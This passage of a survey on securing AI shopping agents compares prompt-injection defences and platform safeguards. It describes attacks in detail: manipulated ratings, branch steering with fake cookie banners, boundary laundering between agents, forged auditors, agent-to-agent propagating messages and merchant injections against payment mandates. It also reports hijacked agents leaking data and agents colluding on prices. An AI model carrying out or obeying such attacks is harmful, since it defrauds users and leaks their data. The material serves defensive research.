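5. Before the purchase, the policy checks that the seller is one of the three shops, that the total is at most $900, and that the delivery address came from the user.

A request for the user's mail in a review has no effect here, because the program has no step that sends mail. The request also can't cause the login code to be posted in the shop's public review form, which browser-level separation would have allowed. If the program had taken the delivery address from a web page, the policy would have blocked the purchase.

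An attacker can still mislead the agent with a false rating. Suppose laptop A deserves its rating of 4.6 and laptop B deserves only 3.8, but text on B's page gets the quarantined model to report 4.9 for B. The program then buys B for $899. CaMeL allows the purchase because every step was in the plan and every value passed the policy.

The fixed program should still reduce some kinds of choice manipulation. If the code sorts laptops by rating, appearing in the top row gives a laptop no advantage, and a badge has no effect unless the program reads badges. But this helps only if the model can write the user's wishes as a rule in advance, such as "best-rated under $900".

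A stricter policy could block any purchase that a web page had influenced. This would stop the false rating from causing a purchase, but it would also prevent the agent from buying any laptop unless the user had already said which one to buy.

### How many tasks survive the policies?

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models to measure how its policy checks affect task completion. CaMeL completed 67% of ordinary tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the checks were off, but only 37.5% with both when they were on. With the checks on, the attack failed in every attack run that finished.

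They also sorted the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never call, so keeping the two models apart should normally be enough to stop it. Only the other 47 really test the policies. In those, with the checks off, the attack got through in only 3 of 141 runs with MiMo-v2.5 and in none with GPT-5.2.

On this benchmark, the policies stopped a few attacks but lost almost half of the useful work. This probably understates how much they help, because the benchmark's attacks weren't written to beat CaMeL. An attacker who could guess the plan would target the values, which only the policies protect.

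The policies block so much because many ordinary requests need untrusted data in a sensitive place. Garby and colleagues give the example of sending a friend $50 using payment details found on the friend's website. Their agent, Randori, handles this through "endorsement", which lets the model mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for a certain action while it is still planning and has not yet read anything.

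Randori completed 75% of the ordinary tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Both successes came from the same case, in which the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No labelling scheme can distinguish the real bill from the fake one. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was also this case.

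*SecureClaw* (2026) also reran CaMeL, on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both reruns come from researchers with a rival system, who may have tuned CaMeL less carefully than their own.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the data, even with the policies switched off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks. Running every agent on CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A model that writes a program before seeing any results has to predict what they will look like, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

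CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *CapLite* (2026), which tests a rival that needs less computation on 15 small models, reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for no defence. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 20 of the 13,935 runs in that comparison.

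### Holes in the labels

CaMeL's guarantee depends on how accurately it tracks data, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in that tracking. Suppose a program changes a value only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program leaves it alone. The unchanged value still counts as public, even though anyone who sees that it didn't change learns that the balance is high.

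That reveals only one yes-or-no fact. But CaMeL retries when a plan fails, and the retry loop lies outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the repeated attempts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

These are flaws in one implementation, and programmers can fix them. Garby and colleagues wrote their implementation in a language that lets a computer check the security proofs, which rules out this class of mistake. The proofs cover only where information can go, not whether it is true.

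### Labels, permissions and separate applications

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels but doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. It asks the planning model for one action at a time and hides the contents of untrusted results from that model. Its design can also let very small values through, such as a yes or no answer to "is it in stock?" An attacker who controls that answer can make it false but can't use it to pass the model an instruction.

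Unlike CaMeL, FIDES has a mathematical proof that untrusted data can't influence protected actions, but the proof covers only one agent loop. FIDES also doesn't track secrets that affect which step the agent takes next, and Garby and colleagues point out that an auditor can't easily tell a deliberate exception from a leak.

Permission systems only limit what an agent can do. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, much as CELLMATE checks web requests. MiniScope tries to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, using permission requests like those on a phone. With either system, the model still reads the hostile page and chooses its next action, so the page can steer it to any action the rules allow.

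In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks against it (a little over 3%) succeeded. Many users would sensibly prefer Progent for low-value errands.

IsolateGPT runs each of an agent's applications in its own environment, and a trusted hub passes requests between them. Installing a shopping application and a mail application doesn't by itself let the first read the second's data. But when a purchase needs a login code from the user's email, the two have to communicate, and someone has to decide whether the request is legitimate.

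| Design | What it guarantees | Who sets the policy | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | Nobody, because the split is fixed | Tasks whose steps depend on a page |
| CaMeL | The same, plus checks on the values each tool receives | The developer | Many tasks that need page content in a sensitive action |
| FIDES | Proven limits on untrusted data, for one type of agent loop | The developer | Speed, because the model plans again at every step |
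| Progent and MiniScope | The agent stays within its permissions | The developer, the user or a model | Protection against misuse of permitted actions |
| IsolateGPT | Applications can't reach one another's data directly | The developer, with the user's approvals | Convenience when applications work together |

Who writes the policy matters a lot. Few people will write rules for every errand, so a model may be asked to write them instead. *CapLite* concludes that when defences let a model write its own security rules, agents complete more tasks but more attacks succeed. In its tests, Progent stopped every attack on only one of the 15 models. Those models were small, and larger ones may well write better rules.

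### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild their agent can use a simpler rule, which Meta published in October 2025. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but the rule's third property also includes purchases and deletions.

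The laptop buyer's agent has all three properties, since it reads reviews, uses the mailbox and card, and places orders. The user could split the errand into two sessions. In the first, a logged-out agent compares laptops and recommends one. In the second, an agent with the card visits only the chosen shop's checkout page. The second session complies with the rule only if the user trusts everything on that page and in the shop's email, so applying the rule requires deciding what counts as untrusted.

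Having only two of the properties doesn't make an agent safe either. If an agent can read and post on a public forum but has no access to private data, a hostile comment could still make it advertise a scam in the user's name. The rule is best used as a quick way to find the agents that need the most attention, and a manager can apply it without reading any code.

### When the plan has to change with the page

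The main objection to fixing a plan in advance is that the web is unpredictable. An online shop might show a cookie banner, run out of stock or ask for a postcode, and an ordinary agent handles these by looking at the page and deciding what to do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planner that never sees the screen could operate a computer. The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it predicts. At each branching point, the quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

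The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 28% at the first attempt. With five attempts it solved 57%, the paper's headline figure.

The lower number seems more relevant to shopping. The 57% includes every task solved in at least one of the five attempts, so an agent could match it in practice only if something could pick out the successful attempt. An agent can safely try five times to change a font, but trying five times to buy a laptop might result in five orders.

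Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on what the screen shows than people assume, but there is less evidence for this in open-ended browsing. Only 46 of OSWorld's 339 automatically scored tasks are listed under the Chrome browser, and many of the others involve office programs with predictable menus. On the 14 Chrome tasks among the 109, the isolated agent solved 8 with five attempts. The researchers also complain that many OSWorld tasks don't depend on the data the agent encounters. A search through unfamiliar shops would probably be harder to plan.

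An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advert imitates a cookie banner. The plan contains a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advert and lands on the attacker's site. As defences, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both checks. The attacker can still use only the steps already in the plan, so an agent whose plan has no payment step can't be steered into a payment.

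*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack on the same design. The agent's program was meant to upvote a particular forum post. The attack misled the model that locates buttons on the screen, aiming to make the agent downvote a different post without altering the program. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because they can't easily distinguish one click from another.

FIDES seems better suited to unpredictable pages because it plans one step at a time. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on a smaller open model, it solved about as many tasks as CaMeL. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

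Sometimes the user wants a page to direct the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who argued that injection can't be eliminated, object that isolation makes an agent ignore genuine approvals in emails along with forged ones. They add that agents normally take some instructions from outside, such as when they load a skill someone else wrote.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' reruns with the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The attack succeeded even though the two models were still separate, because the file's text determined which tools the program called.

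The objection therefore seems right for tasks where a page supplies the steps, but too strong where it supplies only facts. Buying a laptop mostly requires facts from pages. A developer could use a fixed plan for the purchase and let a less restricted agent, without access to the card or the mailbox, do the browsing.

### Teams of CaMeL agents

Dividing the work like this creates a new problem, because the browsing agent has to tell the buying agent what it found. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. One agent fetched the records from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator then passed the summary to a third agent to send.

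The first two agents handled the records as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction, added a step to its plan, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it shows that secure agents can form an insecure system.

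The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The receiving planner can read the instructions in the first part but can only refer by name to the data in the second. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the first part.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion in the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the attacks were not difficult for a recent model. The reasoning behind multi-CaMeL is a stronger argument for it than the drop from 0.2% to zero.

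### What Kaer adds when a policy blocks a step

When a step is blocked, the task usually fails. A team of agents could recover by changing its plan, but often only the agent that failed can explain why, and it may have been hijacked. The false error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments worked because the coordinator read such explanations and acted on them.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, let a team replan without reading the explanation. Suppose the agent comparing laptops tries to use a tool that its part of the job doesn't include:

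1. A gateway between the agents and their tools blocks the call and records the failure.
2. The planner receives one or more of 13 fixed failure reports, such as "capability not granted", and no text from the agent.
3. The planner proposes a repair made from seven kinds of change, such as running the step again, adding a step or giving the job to another agent.
4. Ordinary software checks the new plan against the policies. If the repair needs a permission that the user didn't grant at the start, it asks the user.

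A hijacked agent can falsely report a failure, but it can't write the repair. Mallick and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks that require replanning, with one malicious agent in the team. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence, and ControlValve, an earlier system that fixes in advance which agents may act and in what order. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
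|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Kaer, with failures explained in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |

The last two rows differ only in how an agent reports a failure. Fixed reports cut successful attacks from 199 to 63 out of 820, and lowered task completion by 10 points.

The lost tasks result from the design. If an agent discovers that the figure it needs is on another website, none of the 13 reports can be used to identify that website. When the location or format of the data was unknown, Kaer completed 55% of tasks and Magentic-One completed all of them. With DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Kaer completed 41% of tasks and ControlValve completed 54%, so Kaer's advantage depends on the model.

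Most of the attacks that still worked avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put an instruction in its results, which the next agent read. Kaer doesn't restrict this route. When the researchers had a model check each result, the share of such attacks that Kaer blocked rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both versions of GPT-5.6. Multi-CaMeL closes the same route with labels, so the two designs seem to complement each other, though neither paper tests them together.

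### The cost of asking the user

Nearly all of these designs eventually leave some decisions to a person. The Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties, and Kaer prompts the user about new permissions. Garby and colleagues mention that other researchers have suggested asking the user to confirm tasks that the policies would otherwise block. The user may know whether a request is legitimate, but checking it takes attention that the user hoped to save.

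Suppose an attacker causes one in every 1,000 approval requests, and a careful check takes 20 seconds. The user would spend about five and a half hours on checks per attack, or 11 hours per attack stopped if they notice only half of them. Most people would start approving requests without checking them long before that.

None of these experiments measured how well real users decide, which is a serious gap because so much depends on their decisions. People tend to ignore browser warnings they see often, which suggests they may not decide well here either. A hijacked agent may also be able to trigger permission requests. In Kaer, an agent can report at any time that it lacks a permission, and one suggested repair is to ask the user for it.

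Asking users less often, and about more important things, should help. CaMeL's labels could also make the question more useful by identifying what is wrong. For example, a product could show "The delivery address came from a review, not from you" instead of just "Allow this purchase?" CaMeL's policies already give a reason for each refusal, which the product could display.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could approve the whole plan before it runs. Users would then get one request per errand, and no web page could have influenced what they see. But the plans were programs averaging 213 lines of code, so an ordinary shopper would need a summary and would have to trust whatever wrote it.

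Approval is also weakest against the attack that CaMeL leaves open. If the agent asks the buyer to approve laptop B and shows its price of $899 and its false rating of 4.9, the purchase looks like what they asked for. The buyer would have to look up the reviews to catch the lie.

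## How can platforms keep agents of different owners in check?

Owners can train, sandbox or redesign their own agents, but not other people's. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's, the marketplace that carries their messages may be the only party that can see the whole exchange. Several proposed protections therefore apply to the platform or the payment system.

### What no single owner can see

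In Microsoft's attack through a go-between agent, the target received friendly questions from a colleague, and the go-between received what looked like a request for help. Either owner could have read their own agent's messages without finding anything alarming.

Reid and colleagues explain that organisations keep their own logs and don't combine them by default. No participant can put everyone else's agents in its own test environment either. Reid and colleagues divide the remedies under federated governance into an agreement, which binds the organisations, and shared infrastructure, which carries and checks what their agents send. Some measures need both. A seller could monitor its own agent's reasoning for signs of price-fixing, but it profits if the price-fixing succeeds, so the agreement has to make monitoring compulsory.

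### Matching safeguards to harms

In April 2026, after attacking its internal network of agents, Microsoft Research recommended a set of platform safeguards, almost none of which it had tested.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verified owners and checks that sources are independent | One attacker posing as several witnesses | Proposed |
| Limits on how many times agents can forward a message | Messages that spread from agent to agent | Proposed |
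| Limits on requests and actions | Overload | In use during the attacks, with mixed results |
| Records of which agent told what to whom | Attacks through a go-between | Proposed |
| Quarantine of suspected agents | Outbreaks | Proposed |

Microsoft Research also wants developers to train models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted, and wants people to have a reliable way to step in.

The three false auditors succeeded because their accounts appeared to be independent. If the platform tied every account to a verified person or company, an agent could see that all three had the same owner and count them as one. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that identified only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. People can have good reasons to run many agents, but a vote among these agents would be very weak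 evidence that independent parties agree.

A marketplace can require identity checks, though its members lose some privacy, but nobody can require them on the open web. Reid and colleagues say that standards for agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Credentials are also hard to cancel, so current systems make them expire quickly, which doesn't work well for agents that run for months.

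A platform can know who owns an agent without knowing whether the agent is behaving as its owner wants. The phishing messages that Atlas sent on WhatsApp came from the victim's real account, so they would have passed any identity check.

**Forwarding and rate limits.** Microsoft's circulating message reached all six agents in the test group. If the platform had allowed only three hops, counting the attacker's message as the first, only three agents would have received it. In the earlier model of spread, where each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others on average, a five-round cap would limit an outbreak to about nine new agents. Both figures assume that the platform recognises a forwarded message as the same one. The go-between rewrote its request from scratch, so a counter attached to the text would have restarted at zero.

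Microsoft's platform already limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. The limits on tool use eventually stopped the circulating message. The delay didn't apply to comments, so one agent could add 108 of them to the thread with the false accusation. Extending the delay to comments would have spread those 108 over more than two days, giving a person time to notice, but it would also have slowed every useful conversation on the platform.

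Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign a record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature shows that the organisation stands by the record, but the record could still be false. They also suggest "taint tracing", where the infrastructure tags data with its origin and keeps the tag as agents pass the data on. In the go-between example, a tag from the attacker's request could have followed the questions to the target.

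For the tag to survive rewriting, though, the platform would have to assume that whatever an agent writes depends on everything it has read. After a day on a busy forum, each message might carry hundreds of tags, which would make a warning based on them useless. Records therefore seem more promising for investigating an attack than for stopping one.

Quarantining an agent that seems to be spreading an attack is sensible if the platform picks the right agent, but an attacker could get an innocent one quarantined. On Microsoft's platform, a rule that quarantined agents after enough complaints would have removed the victim of the false accusation. The existing reputation system had a similar weakness, because a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools even if it had been downvoted for defending the victim. A platform should probably base quarantine on records of messages and actions,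 not votes.

In open environments, an outbreak can spread across several platforms, and Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt it. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down other companies' business to contain the outbreak.

### How a few agents' warnings spread

In the most hopeful result from Microsoft's platform, agents spread a privacy norm that nobody had planned. One agent, whose instructions included only a generic line about protecting its principal's private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and Microsoft Research says that new agents adopted the norm before encountering any attack.

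In the model of spread, this lowers the share of agents that comply, and a modest fall can be enough to end an outbreak. However, Microsoft Research does not report refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, and it had no comparison group without the manifesto. The agents may also have refused partly because they had already seen similar attacks.

The manifesto spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation. An attacker could spread a warning the same way, such as one that tells agents to confirm every suspicious message with a "security team" the attacker controls. A platform could publish its own warnings through a channel that agents can verify.

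### What the laptop buyer signs

Payment systems offer a more precise control, because a purchase has a price, a seller and a moment when someone has to authorise it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the best-studied example. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. The protocol uses signed authorisations called mandates. If the user is present, buying a laptop works like this:

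1. The agent agrees on a cart with the shop, and the shop signs a description of the checkout.
2. The agent asks the user's wallet provider which payment methods are available and selects one.
3. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which covers the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.
4. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows both mandates to the user, who approves them.
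5. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes the payment.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the shop's signed checkout. If anyone changes the laptop or the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches, so nobody can attach the approval to a different cart.

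If the user wants to leave before the purchase is made, they first sign "open" mandates with limits, such as a maximum of $900 and a list of permitted shops. These mandates specify the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later uses that key to sign the final, "closed" mandates, which the shop and the wallet provider check against the user's limits.

The shop can therefore verify that the buyer approved this exact cart, or that an agent the buyer had authorised chose it within the buyer's limits. It can't verify why the agent chose that laptop, because the mandates don't include the reviews, product descriptions and messages that led to the choice.

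Card companies are building related systems. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. This partly fixes the problem of shop records looking the same whether the user or an agent acted, but a hijacked agent would still look like one following its user's instructions.

### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

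Google acknowledges this limit in AP2's security document, which says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on limits set by the user to contain the damage. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026) had already shown that injected text could influence an AP2 shopping agent, but only in ten trials of one task.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on AP2's own sample software. The attacker was a merchant who controlled the free text its shop returned, the order of its products and the contents of any cart it signed. The main results come from the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that the sample agents use by default, or from those models' successor.

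| Attack | What went wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to look up another customer | The agent fetched a stranger's payment methods | 90% |
| Instruction to alter the cart | The signed cart didn't match the listing | 56% |
| False claim about a product | The agent chose a more expensive product | 73.3% |

The false claim is the most troubling because it contains no instruction. In the laptop example, a listing might say that the $780 model has been discontinued and that the $899 model replaces it. The agent then picks the $899 laptop. The buyer signs because the purchase looks reasonable, with a cart that matches the listing and a total under $900.

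This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so training can probably help, but shoppers can't check how well a given agent resists. The researchers refined the wording of their attacks against undefended agents before measuring these rates, so typical dishonest listings would presumably succeed less often.

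The sample agent for purchases with the user present worsened the problem by leaving the mandates' limits empty. Limits wouldn't have helped against the lookup attack, because the agent contacts the wallet provider before any mandate exists.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, A-VIP. It stops the agent from naming a customer in a wallet lookup, and it compares the cart with a record of what the shop displayed. These checks blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms. Against the false claim, A-VIP can only ask the user to confirm the purchase. It asks when the agent chooses the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has already set a budget that covers the price. The laptop buyer set a budget of $900, so A-VIP would allow the $899 laptop without asking.

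### Flaws in the payment software

Other published attacks exploit ordinary programming and design errors. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in AP2 v0.2.0. Three are gaps in the specification itself, including a failure to enforce limits on who may receive the money. The researchers confirmed one of the 14 against a running server and the rest by analysing the code. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own testbed, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

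Coinbase's x402, a rival protocol that already carries real traffic, lets a website answer an agent's request with a demand for payment. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 is not yet fully secure by construction. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) says that those five attacks involve weaknesses in both x402's design and its implementations. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) tested x402's deployed software against five rules that a correct payment system must obey, one of which is that nobody can reuse an authorisation, and found violations.

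Programmers can fix errors like these, and mathematical analysis can help find them. Neither will stop a false product description from influencing an agent.

### Filters between agents

A filter can act before the seller's words reach the buyer's agent. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* and tested it on simulated travel planning. One filter converts outside agents' free text into a fixed format for the task. A second reduces the user's data to what the task needs, and a third corrects the user's agent when it strays from the task. The system derives the filters' rules from earlier simulated conversations.

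In the laptop example, the incoming filter might pass on only a model number, a price, a delivery date and whether the item is in stock, so an instruction to forward the user's mail would have no field to go in. The outgoing filter might give the seller a postcode for a delivery quote but withhold the user's calendar and full budget. Withholding the budget would also make it harder for the seller to ask for exactly $899.

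The fixed format reduces flexibility. If the seller offers a free warranty to anyone who collects the laptop on Friday, the filter may drop the offer because the format has no field for it. Kaer's fixed failure reports had a similar drawback.

A lie can also fit the format. For example, an agent could enter "In stock: no" for the cheaper laptop when it is available. Even honest agents may misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can use a field such as "deadline" with different meanings. Rules based on past conversations may not cover a new pretext. Abdelnabi herself later raised this objection, with Bagdasarian, against defences that check only known kinds of context.

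### Markets with a border

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider separating agents' markets from the human economy. They classify such markets by whether people designed them or they arose on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between them and the rest of the economy. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design it otherwise. A less permeable one could contain a crash before it reached people's savings. Reid and colleagues recount how automated trading helped to temporarily wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices in the Flash Crash of 2010.

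A daily limit on cashing out can contain theft, but it can also block honest trade. Suppose agents trade in credits, and the market converts at most $100,000 of credits into dollars each day. An attacker who steals $2 million in credits can cash out only $100,000 on the first day, which leaves time to freeze the rest. But if the market sells 1,000 laptops a day at $900 each, honest sellers need to convert $900,000 a day, so the same limit would prevent most of the trade.

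Separation therefore seems better suited to agents that trade things with no immediate use outside their own market, such as computing time within one company, than to agents that shop. Separation is also mostly a proposal. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has deployed at scale the "mission economies" that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, in which agents' markets would serve a shared social goal.

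A cooling-off period is a milder kind of separation. Reid and colleagues recommend "clearance periods", during which a principal can cancel a transaction before it becomes final. In their example, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, so it closes the deal under the old limit. A clearance period would let the company cancel, but the seller would have to keep the goods off the market in the meantime, which could recreate the problem of agents reserving laptops they never buy.

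### Who answers for a bad purchase?

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets parties use mandates as evidence in a dispute. If someone altered the cart after the buyer approved it, the evidence would favour the buyer. If a false claim led the agent to buy the wrong laptop, the evidence might favour the seller, because the buyer's signature is on the purchase. However, a mandate does not determine who is legally responsible.

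Existing law only partly settles who bears the loss from a hijacked purchase. The US Truth in Lending Act generally limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A hijacked agent had the buyer's permission to use the card, and the definition doesn't settle whether that permission extends to a purchase an attacker chose.

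The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, so owners who tell their agents to fix prices with competitors clearly risk liability. The law is less clear if the agents agreed on a minimum price in messages their owners never read, and even less clear if they only matched one another's prices without exchanging messages.

Reid and colleagues leave it to regulators and legal scholars to work out how existing law applies to agents. They note that the law currently depends on identifying a principal who bears obligations, and that some harms result from many reasonable actions with no decisive contributor to sue. In the meantime, a marketplace's participation agreement can specify who bears which losses and who settles disputes. The laptop buyer can rely on those terms only when buying from a shop that has accepted them.
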